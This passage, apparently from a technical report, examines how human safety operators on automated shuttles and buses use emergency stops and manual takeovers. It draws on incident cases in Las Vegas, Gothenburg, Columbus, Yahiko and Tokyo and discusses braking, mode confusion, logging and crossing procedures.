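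An operator who is holding a hand-held control does not have to step to the wall to stop the shuttle. The Navya's controller can engage the emergency brake. In manual mode, the brake also comes on if the attendant releases the main control button, so the shuttle stops if the attendant faints or drops the controller. This safeguard does not apply during automated driving, when nobody has to hold the button down.

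A stop worn on a belt or neck strap stays with the operator, which would suit someone who helps passengers aboard or who walks beside the vehicle, as the second operator in Singapore's 2014 trial could. But a wireless stop depends on a radio link, and the designer has to decide what the shuttle should do when the link drops. If the shuttle brakes hard each time, a flat battery in the stop can cause passengers to fall. If it keeps driving, the operator may not know that the button has stopped working. A worn stop therefore makes more sense as an addition to wired buttons than as a replacement.

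Passengers can also reach buttons on an open wall. This helps if the attendant collapses or misses a hazard that a passenger has seen. But passengers don't know what the shuttle is about to do, and a nervous newcomer may press the button because the shuttle doesn't seem to be slowing enough for a cyclist, even when it is slowing normally. Passengers may also lean on a button by mistake. They should probably have access when only one member of staff is aboard, with a cover or a recessed button to prevent accidental presses.

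Unlike an emergency stop, the call button described in *Report Focus groups Safety on board of driverless buses* (2025), a Swedish study of passengers' experience, gets the attention of a remote operator. The operator can see inside the bus, but passengers can only hear the operator. Software also looks for particular patterns of movement on board and alerts the operator when somebody may need help. These systems could help a passenger who feels ill or threatened, but they are far too slow to protect a pedestrian in front of the bus. On the Navya, an intercom button to the manufacturer's control centre in France was beside the touch screen, on the same side of the cabin as the emergency stops. Where both kinds of button are close together, a frightened passenger needs to be able to tell them apart at a glance.

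### Las Vegas, 8 November 2017

The collision the NTSB investigated happened on the shuttle's first day of public service. The shuttle was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on a right-turn-only loop of about a kilometre through the city centre. Just after noon, it turned into South 6th Street, where a delivery truck was reversing into an alley.

The automated driving system detected the truck at 45 m, roughly the limit of its laser sensors, and tracked it continuously. The shuttle began to slow at 30 m. Its software was set to stop it 3 m from any obstacle in its path. When the shuttle was 3.1 m from the truck and moving at 0.9 km/h, the attendant pressed one of the emergency stops as a precaution. The shuttle stopped, and the truck kept reversing.

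The attendant and passengers waved at the truck driver, and the attendant slapped the window. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit the shuttle's lower left front corner. The impact dented a body panel and scuffed the tyre, but nobody was hurt, and both vehicles stayed in service.

The truck driver had delivered in the area for at least 15 years and knew that the shuttle was automated. He saw it coming and assumed that it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then watched the parked cars across the street, and after that a pedestrian in the alley. By the time he looked right again, his truck was hitting the shuttle. When investigators recreated the scene, they could see parts of the shuttle from his seat, through the windows and in the mirrors. The police cited him for backing into a one-way, outbound-only alley.

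Pressing the button made almost no difference, because the shuttle was due to stop within another 10 cm anyway. The attendant had noticed the danger and stopped the vehicle, but he could not effectively warn the other driver or move the shuttle out of the way, because the horn and the manual driving controls were on the hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin.

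Eleven seconds is about four times the average takeover time in the experiments described earlier. The truck covered the last 3 m at an average of only 1 km/h. If the attendant had been holding the controller, he could have sounded the horn within a second or two. He might also have backed the shuttle up a few metres, if the road behind was clear and he could release the emergency brakes quickly. Because the controller was put away, he would first have had to fetch it and switch the shuttle to manual mode.

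The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time. He also said that manual mode was not designed or intended for emergencies, which matched the policy Keolis reported to NTSB. Yet Keolis had told NHTSA that attendants could take control if needed and that the vehicle was fully equipped for this. In practice, attendants used the controller to load the shuttle onto a tow truck, park it and drive round stationary obstacles. A regulator reading the application would have expected a safety driver, rather than an attendant whose role in an emergency was to press the stop button.

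The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away. It listed as a contributing factor that the attendant was not "in a position to take manual control of the vehicle in an emergency". Keolis then told its attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. That puts the horn within reach, although a second horn button next to each emergency stop would have been a simpler way to do this.

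### When the danger is moving

The Las Vegas shuttle stopped, but the truck still hit it. An emergency stop removes only the vehicle's own speed. If a shuttle travelling at 15 km/h meets a truck reversing towards it at 10 km/h, they approach each other at 25 km/h. Stopping the shuttle reduces this to 10 km/h, which is worthwhile, but the danger remains unless the truck driver also stops.

Stopping can be the wrong choice when another vehicle approaches from the side, because the shuttle may stop in that vehicle's path. The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*, an entry in an online incident register, describes a smaller collision in Gothenburg that comes close to this case. In June 2021, a pickup backed out of its parking space and hit a shuttle that was driving itself at about 16 km/h. The tow hook left a dent near the shuttle's rear door and a hole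 in the fibreglass. The safety driver stopped the shuttle manually, either just before or just after the impact. Since the damage was near the rear door, most of the shuttle had probably passed the parking space. If so, an earlier hard stop would have kept it in the pickup's way for longer, while continuing for another second might have avoided the collision.

Stopping creates a new danger when another vehicle is following closely. While the two vehicles travel at nearly the same speed, the gap between them closes slowly or not at all, but once the front one stops, the gap closes at the full speed of the one behind. An operator who can see the road behind can take this into account, but someone facing forwards with a hand on a wall button may not know what is there.

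### Passengers who fall

A hard stop can also injure people inside a shuttle, even if it hits nothing. On 20 February 2020, a shuttle made by the French company EasyMile was pulling away from a stop in Columbus, Ohio, at 7.1 mph (11 km/h) when it braked suddenly and a passenger fell from her seat to the floor. Five days later, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. The shuttles could still use the roads without passengers.

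The stop happened without anyone pressing a button. The local operator, Smart Columbus, traced it to a slight deviation in the steering, which triggered an internal safety mechanism that applied the brakes (*Slight deviation in steering caused February sudden stop incident*, Mass Transit, 2020). EasyMile called this "the safest response" and argued that trams and underground trains sometimes brake more abruptly (Smart Cities Dive, 2020).

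The comparison with trams is partly fair, but it doesn't make hard braking much safer for passengers. When a vehicle brakes, an unbelted passenger keeps moving until something slows them down, normally friction with the seat and floor or a grip on a handrail. At 7.1 mph they are moving at 3.2 m/s, about the speed a person reaches by falling half a metre, which is enough to injure an older passenger. Low speed gives good protection to a pedestrian in front of a shuttle because the shuttle can stop in a short distance, but stopping that quickly throws the passengers forward.

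In May 2020, NHTSA approved EasyMile's plan to return to service. According to Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people*, the plan had six corrective actions, including a software update to prevent the conditions behind the Columbus stop and more training for attendants in passenger safety and emergency response. EasyMile and the shuttle operators also had to fit seat belts, stop passengers from standing and warn them about sudden stops. Knight explained in *NHTSA OKs EasyMile's Resumption of U.S. Passenger Operations* that the warnings would be given through signs and audio announcements. In *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension*, EasyMile presented the outcome as a sign of confidence in driverless technology, with guidelines that would apply to every autonomous shuttle imported into the United States.

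Of these measures, a seat belt protects a seated passenger the most, if the passenger wears it. The Las Vegas shuttle of 2017 already had lap belts on all but three of its seats, and the city and the motoring club that sponsored the service had asked passengers to use them. But people on a ten-minute trip may not bother to buckle up, and an attendant has to check. Checking takes the attendant's attention off the road each time the shuttle leaves a stop, which is when the sudden braking in Columbus happened.

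A ban on standing is easier to enforce, since an attendant can see at once who is standing, but it reduces capacity. The Las Vegas Navya had room for 11 seated passengers and 4 standing, so the rule would remove about a quarter of its places. Announcements cost almost nothing but probably achieve the least, because a passenger who has heard the same warning on 20 uneventful trips has little reason to keep holding on.

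None of this protects an attendant who stands, as the one in Las Vegas did. Even test drivers in cars have been hurt. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reported that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres had injured test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, some of whom needed months off work. Mogg (2026), in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*, also blamed hard braking. Shuttles are slower, but a standing attendant has no seat or belt, and one who has just fallen cannot help anyone else. A belted seat would protect the attendant but might put the wall buttons out of reach, so the stop, and preferably the horn, would have to move to the seat.

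### Gothenburg, 25 May 2026

The clearest case of a stop putting a vehicle at risk of being hit from behind involved a larger vehicle, a Karsan e-ATAK bus on a 2.6 km route through central Gothenburg. The bus company Vy ran it for Västtrafik, the regional public transport organiser, with a safety driver on board to take control if necessary. RTÉ reported that the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, had approved the trial until 31 July 2027. Passenger service on the first day lasted about an hour.

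The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises the account in Vy's internal investigation, which the agency released in November. The bus was driving itself down the street when an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly to reduce speed. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automated driving system braked hard, stopping the bus from 27 km/h in 2.84 s. A tram following about 12 m behind at 28 km/h ran into the back of the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, although some passengers went to emergency care to be checked.

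After a human braked gently, the vehicle braked hard. The bus slowed at an average of 2.6 m/s², a little less than the 3 m/s² in the earlier worked examples. The peak may have been higher, but the average was not extreme. The braking was dangerous because a tram was only a second and a half behind.

If the bus slowed down steadily, it needed 10.7 m to stop, so the tram had 22.7 m before it reached the back of the bus. Judging by its speed at impact, the tram started to brake about 2.3 s after the bus, with only 4.4 m left, if it braked as hard as the bus did. To stop in that distance, it would have had to brake at 6.9 m/s², far more than steel wheels on steel rails normally allow.

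Had the bus braked more gently, the tram would have had more room. The table assumes the same gap, the same speeds and the same 2.3 s before the tram begins to brake:

| Braking by the bus | Distance the bus needs to stop | Braking the tram needs to avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s² | 28.1 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s² | 18.8 m | 2.4 m/s² |
| 2.0 m/s² | 14.1 m | 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 m/s² (the actual average) | 10.7 m | 6.9 m/s² |

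The tram could have avoided the collision by braking at 1.5 m/s², which is less hard than the bus braked. This estimate is somewhat generous, because a tram driver may take longer to notice gentle braking. But the difference is large, and it supports graded braking, in which the vehicle brakes only as hard as the situation requires.

Braking more gently, at 1.5 m/s², would have lengthened the bus's stopping distance by 8 m. The hard stop would have been right, despite the tram, if a child had been standing in those 8 m, but it was a poor choice for a passing tour bus. To choose well, the automated driving system has to estimate how likely and how severe a collision would be, both ahead and from behind. It has to do this before it brakes, because easing off halfway through gains little.

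The Columbus stop is a harder case because the fault was in the steering. From 11 km/h, a shuttle stops in 1.7 m if it brakes at 3 m/s² and in 5.0 m if it brakes at 1 m/s². The extra 3.3 m might well be acceptable on an empty street, but not beside a crowded pavement when nobody knows which way the wheels will turn. EasyMile's defence of the hard stop is reasonable if the fault was real. A slight deviation probably did not justify braking that hard, which may be why the remedy included a software update as well as seat belts.

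A safety driver can vary the pressure on a brake pedal, but a button like the Navya's applies full braking at once. A two-stage button would give attendants some of the same choice, with a light press for a firm but controlled stop and a hard press for full braking. In a panic, though, most people would probably press it as hard as they could.

Karsan and Vy gave different but compatible explanations of the Gothenburg collision. Karsan said that the system had "functioned as designed" and that the tram had followed too closely, according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. Vy agreed that the tram had probably not kept enough distance, but added that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Both accounts can be true because a system can work as designed and still brake in a way that other road users do not expect.

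The transport agency was more concerned with the safety driver. According to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026), which relays the Swedish trade magazine Bussmagasinet, Vy's risk assessments had already identified this kind of traffic situation. One of the most important precautions was for the safety driver to take control, but the driver only touched the brake lightly, which slowed the bus but left the automated driving system in control.

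This precaution was not easy to apply, because the driver would have had to take over before the bus braked. That meant predicting that the software would react strongly to a vehicle that a human driver might simply have let pass. Once the hard braking began, the bus stopped in less than three seconds, so a driver who needed one or two seconds to respond would have been too late to do much about it. An unannounced failure also requires the operator to anticipate what the vehicle will do, but in that case the operator has to recognise in time that it is not going to brake.

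The agency revoked the permit in early July, as Ålandstidningen's *Självkörande buss krockade* (2026) reported. According to magyarbusz.info, the accident was only part of the reason, because the agency had already found shortcomings during the approval process in how the bus behaved in certain situations and in the safety driver's ability to intervene. Vy had made changes, but the collision convinced the agency that they were not enough. Västtrafik later ended this part of the project. Its project manager, Per Nyrenius, concluded that traffic in central Gothenburg was too complex for the current technology, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*.

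## Taking manual control of steering and speed

In a manual takeover, a human takes control of both speed and steering from the automated system. The Gothenburg driver's light touch on the brake slowed the bus but did not complete a takeover. An incomplete takeover can be more dangerous than none. People also sometimes leave automated mode without noticing, or take over successfully and then steer into something.

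### From the first doubt to the hand-back

One of the fullest accounts of takeovers in a bus with ordinary controls comes from MultiCAV, a British project that ran an automated electric minibus around a business park near Didcot in 2023 and later to the town's railway station. For *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024) interviewed the trainer and all six safety operators, who were bus drivers with 4 to 16 years' experience.

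On the station route, the operators had instructions to drive manually at a bridge with traffic signals. They also had to take over at unexpected roadworks. They learned where the bus tended to brake harshly, and often took over just before those places to spare the passengers. In other situations, the rule was "if in doubt, take back control". The trainer's test was whether the bus was doing something dangerous that the operator would not do.

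Operators take over less readily as they gain experience. In the first weeks they took over "for every small reason". Later, one of them would let the bus wander until it started to cross the white line. Another did not take control immediately when the bus went up on a kerb at a roundabout, because it usually corrected itself. Flower and colleagues report that both routes ran without safety incidents or near misses, so apparently no one counted the kerb event as either.

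Operators released the automation by pressing the accelerator, turning the wheel or, most often, pressing the brake. The trainer found that most people's natural reaction was the correct one. Ordinary controls have an advantage here because an alarmed driver brakes or steers anyway, and the same movement switches off the automation. The designer still has to decide how firm that movement must be. A knee against the wheel can switch off the automation if the threshold is too low, while too high a threshold lets a driver brake gently without taking over from the software, as happened in Gothenburg.

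If the automation's steering command ends abruptly in a bend, the bus can leave its path before the driver takes over. Suppose a bus is following a bend with a radius of 15 m at 20 km/h when its steering motor releases and the wheels straighten. If the driver takes one second to turn the wheel, the bus travels 5.6 m straight ahead and ends up about 1 m outside its path, enough to reach a kerb or an oncoming car. A driver whose hands are already on the wheel avoids most of this deviation.

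An operator who takes manual control is also responsible for the vehicle while it is stopped. In April 2025, an Osaka Metro driver switched to manual control after an error message appeared, let two passengers off, and left the seat to fetch a phone and look up the manual. The bus rolled down a gentle slope into a concrete wall, according to The Machine Record's *An Osaka Metro autonomous EV bus rolled into a concrete wall*. The company investigated a mechanical fault as well as the driver's actions, but a driver who knew the procedure for common error messages would have had no reason to leave the seat.

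Handing control back takes more care than taking it, because the vehicle may not enter automated mode when requested. The driver has to line the bus up with its route, check that the system is ready, request automated mode, and then confirm that the mode has changed before letting go of the controls. The bus may also move abruptly straight afterwards. One MultiCAV operator found its quick acceleration to 20 mph (32 km/h) on entering automated mode "a bit scary".

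Drivers often take manual control and then hand it back. *自動運転実証事業結果について*, the Japanese city of Kumamoto's report on a 2025 trial, puts the automated share of the driving at 85.1% over 179 runs, or 90.7% excluding runs that drivers had to complete entirely by hand because of a fault. The city also reported that the vehicle occasionally failed to enter automated mode. *令和７年度自動運転バス実証事業の報告について* (2026), from the city of Tottori, reports that 95.9% of the distance was automated over 42 runs on a 4.7 km route. The rest amounts to about 190 m of manual driving per run, which presumably means at least one takeover and one hand-back on most runs.

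### Half in control

*地域コミッティ向け事故事例紹介* (2025), a casebook for local organisers from Japan's transport ministry, reconstructs several takeovers that went wrong. The ministry knew of eight accidents and incidents related to automated functions in trials from 2022 to 2024, five of them in 2024. The casebook distinguishes manual driving, in which a human does everything, from manual intervention, in which a human works one or more controls during partly automated driving. Much of the trouble arose because drivers confused the two, or because the software handled the mix of human and automated control badly.

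In one case, a bus climbing a slope slowed for a stationary vehicle. The driver steered round it but left the automation in control of the accelerator. Once the way ahead was clear, the software commanded more speed, the gearbox changed down, and the bus surged forward. A passenger on a sideways-facing seat fell and was hurt. The driver's steering was sensible, and an experienced bus driver would have expected it to turn off the automation completely.

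The opposite division of control caused another accident. During a preparatory run, the software steered through a gentle left-hand bend while the driver worked the accelerator and brake. Part of the automated driving system failed, and the steering turned the wrong way. The vehicle should have gone to a minimal risk condition, but the driver's use of the pedals blocked that function. The driver then grabbed the wheel and braked, but too late to avoid hitting a roadside structure.

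In two further cases, the emergency arose only because the driver mistook manual mode for automated mode. One driver accidentally switched to manual on a straight road and did not notice, so nobody steered as the bus drifted left. The other had driven manually round a parked car before a bend and then tried to return to automated driving. The conditions for automated driving were not met, so the bus stayed in manual mode while the driver waited for the wheel to turn by itself. Both buses hit roadside structures.

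On a straight road, a bus in manual mode with nobody steering feels much like a bus that is driving itself. A small icon is a poor way to tell them apart, because the driver should be looking at the road. A distinct sound for each mode change would work better, with a much more insistent one when the system rejects an attempt to hand control back. If the vehicle allows a human to control only steering or only speed, the mode display should show the two separately. It would be safer still if any firm human input made the automation release both.

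The ministry recommends providing warnings that help people notice their mistakes, and keeping automatic obstacle avoidance on at all times. Keeping it on might have prevented the last two collisions. But if automatic braking stays active in manual mode, the vehicle may make a needless hard stop even after a driver takes over to prevent it. Designers could leave the braking on as a backup but make it less sensitive while a human is driving, provided that drivers know exactly what remains on.

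### A wheel and pedals, or a hand-held controller

The MultiCAV drivers could take control by reflex, but an attendant on a shuttle without a driving seat has to go through several steps. The attendant must have the controller in hand (in Las Vegas it was in a closed compartment), select manual mode, and find the right stick or button before moving the vehicle. These steps are easy in a depot, but when a truck is approaching, each one takes time and can go wrong.

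An attendant facing the back of the shuttle, perhaps to talk to a passenger, can easily steer the wrong way because the vehicle's left side is on their right. If they push the stick away from a danger as they see it, the shuttle turns towards the danger. A steering wheel fixed in front of a seat prevents this mistake. It also lets the driver feel the angle of the front wheels, whereas a sprung thumb stick returns to the centre and does not.

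Hand-held controllers are useful when nothing is urgent, because the operator can stand wherever the view is best, even outside, to guide a shuttle past a badly parked van or onto a tow truck. But experience driving buses probably transfers poorly to a thumb stick. Flower and colleagues attribute part of the easy transition at MultiCAV to the operators' experience and suggest stricter selection and extra training for people who lack it. That advice is even more important for an attendant who must also learn an unfamiliar control.

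Limiting the speed is one way to make such a controller safer. In November 2026 Japan's transport ministry published draft rules for vehicles with no driver's seat, according to 日本時事新聞's *運転席の無い自動運転車を想定、保安基準に新区分 国交省が省令案で意見募集* (2026). The rules would create a class of vehicles that cannot exceed 6 km/h unless the automated driving system is in use. An operator who responds in 1.2 s and brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 2.5 m at 6 km/h, compared with 11.8 m at 20 km/h. At the lower speed, a clumsy movement of the stick is much more likely to scrape a panel than injure someone, although a person standing next to the shuttle would still be at risk.

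### When an override counts as a safety measure

Organisations that run trials nearly always list the human as a safety measure. BSI's *PAS 1881:2026*, the British technical standard for trial safety cases, allows them to rely on overrides to reduce risk only if the safety case covers "assurance of overrides". This means evidence that the controls let the human intervene appropriately, both in emergencies and in proactive takeovers before anything has gone wrong.

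The standard requires the on-board human to monitor the vehicle and its surroundings continuously and be able to intervene immediately. An attendant whose controller is in a cupboard would struggle to meet that requirement. The standard covers only people inside the vehicle. This limit does not ban supervision from beside the vehicle or from a control room, but an organisation cannot apply the standard's argument for an on-board human to a remote one.

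An override works only if the human notices the problem, chooses the right control and operates it, the electronics accept the input, and the vehicle responds. Suppose the equipment succeeds 999 times in 1,000. If the human misses one dangerous failure in seven, as drivers did in the simulator study by Wang, He and colleagues, the override works only about 85% of the time. Making the electronics ten times more reliable would change that figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A safety case that tests the equipment but assumes the human will respond therefore misses the larger source of failure.

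Even a good driver with a perfect override can have too little time to take control. On 29 August 2025, a bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial in Hachioji was driving itself at about 20 km/h when it suddenly swerved left and hit a roadside tree at around 10 km/h. It was carrying 12 passengers and three crew, and three people had minor injuries. In *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), the metropolitan government traced the swerve to a design flaw present since development. The software had read an old target position and steered back towards it.

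That position was 22 seconds out of date, according to The Machine Record's *A Level 2 autonomous bus on a Tokyo Metropolitan Government trial*, and the bus was going too slowly for the limiter on sharp steering to act. The collision avoidance function did not activate either. By a rough calculation, a bus at 20 km/h that suddenly turns on a 10 m radius moves 2 m sideways in 1.2 s, about as long as an attentive driver needs to respond. No realistic amount of training would make the driver a dependable safeguard against such a swerve, so the software has to limit how sharply it can steer, including at low speeds.

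Training matters more for failures that leave a few seconds. MultiCAV's operators trained for less than two days in all, with a morning in a classroom, and two or three hours on an off-road track and four hours on the route, shared among the six of them. They had no formal test, but each had to drive at least two loops of the route. The trainer and operators were satisfied, and nothing serious went wrong, but Flower and colleagues did not measure takeover times. The confidence operators expressed in interviews is weak evidence that an override will work in an emergency.

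The Japanese ministry recommends thorough training in handling abnormal situations after each of its cases involving automated functions. It also lists, as a cause of accidents, training that forbids drivers to use controls such as the accelerator, and advises organisers against such restrictions. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report commissioned by the UK's Department for Transport, would require operating companies to show how they select, train and assess staff, and to consider what they can reasonably expect of a human in a safety-critical role.

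Staged failures on a closed track would also be useful for this assessment. An instructor could make the steering drift, refuse a hand-back without warning the trainee, or call for an emergency stop while the trainee is holding the controller. Operators would repeat the exercise after each software update.

### Yahiko, 12 April 2026

Yahiko, a village in Niigata Prefecture, ran a small automated bus called Miko-pyon-go for residents and tourists. According to the prefecture, a contractor, Sawafuku, ran the service with an operator on board, while one person in a monitoring centre watched at all times and worked with the operator if an alert came in.

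On 12 April 2026, an autonomous bus in Yahiko, Japan, detected people ahead near a public square and then switched to manual operation. This order of events comes from OECD's *Pedestrians Injured in Autonomous Bus Accident in Yahiko, Japan* (2026), a short machine-generated summary, so the details deserve some caution. Under the operator's manual control, the bus mounted the pavement and struck and injured two pedestrians. Their injuries were minor, according to The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026*, which draws on local press reports.

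If the summary is right, the automated driving system had already detected the people, which is the step that fails in the most feared accidents. The bus might well have stopped safely if the operator had left it alone or pressed an emergency stop. Taking over added the risk that the operator would steer wrongly.

Neither account explains why the bus left the road. The OECD summary mentions possible human error during manual driving, which could mean that the operator turned the wrong way, accelerated instead of braking, or misjudged the width of the bus. The wheels may also have responded late to the controls, or human and automated control may have been mixed, as in the ministry's casebook. Each cause would need a different remedy, so other villages would need a more specific finding than "human error" before they could act on it.

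In June the village told the Tsubame-Yahiko regional public transport council (2026) that the police investigation would probably take a long time because people had been hurt. The village suspended the bus for the whole fiscal year. Any later service would depend on reliable safety measures and national funding.

Fumiaki Todo, a professor at Niigata University and a vice-chair of the council, asked how the village would find out what kind of service the police and residents would consider safe. He pointed out that even Japanese engineers might not understand the vehicle's specifications. The village accepted that technical approval alone would not justify a restart.

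A village-appointed committee held its third and last meeting on 26 November and presented a draft report. Local press accounts mention eight problems, including weak risk assessment, too little training in manual intervention, a vague division of roles with the contractor, and a culture in the village administration that put showing results ahead of safety. The bus had already caused two accidents before April.

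The criticism of risk assessment matters because assessors can easily list the human operator as the remedy for every software failure and forget that taking over is itself a hazard. They could have considered what would happen if an operator took over on the road beside the square with people on the pavement. They might have concluded that the operator should only stop the vehicle.

The roles may be vague because of how the project began. According to Yahiko's project slides (2023), the village required its partner to have experience with automated driving in snow and with long-term remote monitoring. Neither requirement concerned manual intervention. The only applicant was BOLDLY, a SoftBank subsidiary, and the on-board operators later came from a different company. In an arrangement like this, the technology supplier and the operators' employer can each assume that the other has trained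 the operators.

The slides also record a national grant of 140 million yen, under a scheme that paid the full cost. People running a public project that depends on grants have an obvious reason to show that its bus is running. This makes the committee's criticism of the culture easier to understand, though it does not prove that funding pressure caused the accident. Two earlier accidents should have been a reason to stop and retrain. The committee's report is due before the village assembly on 8 December 2026, and the village has not decided whether to resume the service.

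### Recording who was driving

On 27 February 2026, a shuttle bus carrying a driver and two passengers hit the kerb of a median strip in Shin-Kiba, Tokyo, with its right front wheel. Nobody was hurt. The bus was a Tier IV Minibus 2.0, with automated functions that the driver had to supervise. According to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*, which draws on press reports from that day and the next, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government could not say whether the bus had been in automated or manual mode. The government put ordinary buses on the route and postponed another trial, due to start on 1 March, because it used the same type of system.

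The city of Komatsu was quicker to report what had happened after a similar accident in May. A bus with no passengers touched a kerb at the railway station, and the driver stopped it manually. One day later, the city reported in *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の発生と今後の対応について* (2026) that the bus had been in automated mode and that its logs showed a late steering response on the automated side. Investigators then inspected the steering from the wheel to the tyres and re-enacted the accident at the depot and the station, according to Komatsu's follow-up report (2026). Tier IV was a partner in Komatsu too, so the slower answer in Tokyo may have been due more to data access than to the vehicle.

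Knowing the mode settles less than people expect. In December 2021 a shuttle in Whitby, Ontario, hit a tree and seriously injured the attendant on board. Police later said that it had been in manual mode. As in Yahiko, that tells us who was supposed to be driving, but not whether the attendant steered wrongly, the controls failed or the attendant knew which mode was active. A recorder has to answer those questions separately:

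| Question after an accident | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Who controlled the steering, and who controlled the speed? | The mode of each, with the time of every change |
| Did a human or the software command the movement? | Every input to the wheel, pedals, stick and buttons, alongside the software's commands |
| Did the vehicle respond correctly? | Actual wheel angle, brake pressure and speed |
| Could the operator tell which mode was active? | Displays, sounds and any refused change of mode |
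| What path was the software trying to follow? | Estimated position, target position and the age of both |

The third row would reveal a late steering response like Komatsu's, and the last would reveal Hachioji's old target position. All the data need a common clock and frequent samples. At 20 km/h a bus travels 5.6 m in a second, so a log with one entry per second could miss an entire swerve. Ten entries per second would reduce the distance travelled between entries to 56 cm.

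HORIBA MIRA recommends that test programmes also record harmless failures, such as not detecting a pedestrian who never enters the vehicle's path. The kerb incident at the MultiCAV roundabout is another example. By reviewing such events, an operating company can see that a safety operator waits too long to take control and correct the habit before anyone is hurt.

### Stopping first, steering second

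Yahiko is a strong argument for giving operators only the duty to stop the vehicle. A stop button works the same way whichever direction the operator is facing. Pressing it cannot steer a bus onto a pavement, and it takes far less practice than manual driving. Even the experienced MultiCAV drivers usually took over with the brake.

Operators can make mistakes even with simple controls. In another of the ministry's cases, a bus came too close to a stop because of an error in its programmed route. The operator meant to press the emergency stop button but pressed the ordinary stop button, so the bus slowed gently and hit the kerb. Similarly named buttons with different effects can remove much of the advantage of a stop-only duty.

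A correct stop can also leave people in danger, as it did in Las Vegas, where the attendant could not move the shuttle away from the reversing truck. On 30 January 2025, an automated bus turning left at a junction in Kumamoto stopped for a pedestrian who was partly off the pavement, and a regular bus hit it from behind. The city found no fault in the automated system. It decided in *自動運転バスの事故状況及び今後の対応について* (2025) that the bus should keep stopping for such pedestrians, but that the operator should also steer manually where the surrounding traffic required it.

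That remedy is sensible if the operator takes over before the junction and drives the whole turn. It is much riskier if the operator waits for the bus to brake and then tries to steer round the pedestrian while checking for traffic behind. The operator would have to take over quickly close to people on foot, which is what went wrong in Yahiko.

For a shuttle with a hand-held controller, the better rule is for the operator to stop and look around before moving the vehicle. After the operator selects manual mode, moving 5 m at 6 km/h takes 3 s. That would probably have been quick enough in Las Vegas, but not in Gothenburg, where a tram was so close behind. Where heavy or fast traffic follows that closely, a route needs either graded braking or a safety driver in a proper seat who takes over before the difficult stretch.

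## The safety operator's duties at crossings

The places where a shuttle's route crosses other people's paths can be found on a map, so the operating company can decide in advance who does what at each crossing. The safety operator can make a mistake there by failing to stop a shuttle that moves off when it should wait, or by sending it off when it was right to wait.

### Why crossings are hard

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers the 1.5 m between the kerb and the edge of a shuttle's path in about 1.1 s, roughly as long as an attentive operator takes to respond. Once the pedestrian has clearly started to cross, the operator can often only make the impact less severe. The operator therefore has to decide to slow down earlier, while the pedestrian is still on the pavement and may not intend to cross.

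People who approach from the side are also harder to notice. If a shuttle and a pedestrian are on course to collide, each moving in a straight line at a constant speed, the pedestrian stays at the same angle in the operator's view. She gets larger but does not move across the scene, so a window pillar can hide her the whole way. With the shuttle travelling at 20 km/h, she would be about 14 degrees to one side of its heading, and at 10 km/h about 27 degrees. The operator of a slower shuttle therefore has more time but must watch a wider area.

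Position and speed don't show what a person is about to do. Someone waiting to cross may stand in the same spot as someone waiting for a friend. Drivers look for other clues, such as which way a person is facing or whether an adult is holding a child's hand, but they still make mistakes.

Where there are no traffic lights, drivers and pedestrians often settle who goes first by making eye contact or waving each other on. On a shuttle, the attendant at the front window may not be in control of the vehicle, so the software could move it off just as the attendant waves a pedestrian across. Operators should therefore hold the shuttle with a brake or stop control before they wave anybody on. A wave doesn't help blind pedestrians, who have to judge by ear what a nearly silent electric vehicle is doing.

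### Four ways to divide the work

A human and an automated driving system can share a crossing in four main ways:

| Arrangement | If the operator does nothing | The likelier error |
|---|---|---|
| Veto: the vehicle goes unless the operator stops it | The vehicle crosses | Failing to stop a wrong move |
| Confirmation: the vehicle waits until the operator approves | The vehicle stays where it is | Approving a wrong move |
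| Speed control: the operator accelerates and brakes, the software steers | Depends on the control, but a well-designed one stops the vehicle | Setting off too early, or expecting the software to brake |
| Manual driving: the operator steers, accelerates and brakes | As for speed control, but nobody steers | An ordinary driving error, or confusion about who is driving |

If the operator has a veto, the vehicle crosses unless the operator stops it. This keeps traffic moving and requires no action from the operator at most crossings, but an operator who is distracted for a moment can fail to stop a wrong move.

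When a shuttle must wait for the operator's confirmation before crossing, a distracted operator causes a delay. The main risk is then a mistaken confirmation, because the operator has to predict what everyone nearby will do over the next few seconds. If the operator looks both ways and presses the button a second later, a shuttle accelerating at 0.8 m/s² takes another 3.5 s to reach a crossing 5 m ahead. In those 4.5 s, a pedestrian can walk 6.3 m and a cyclist at 15 km/h can travel nearly 19 m, so the operator has to check for people approaching the crossing as well as people already on it.

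The operator cannot count on correcting a mistake after the shuttle sets off. With an operator response time of 1.2 s and braking at 3 m/s², the shuttle stops short of the crossing only if the danger becomes visible within 1.9 s of setting off. If the danger appears in the remaining 1.6 s of the approach, the operator responds too late. Software that responds in 0.3 s could still stop the shuttle for a danger that appears up to 2.8 s after it sets off. The software should therefore keep checking for danger after the operator approves the move, and the approval should expire if the shuttle has not moved within a second or two.

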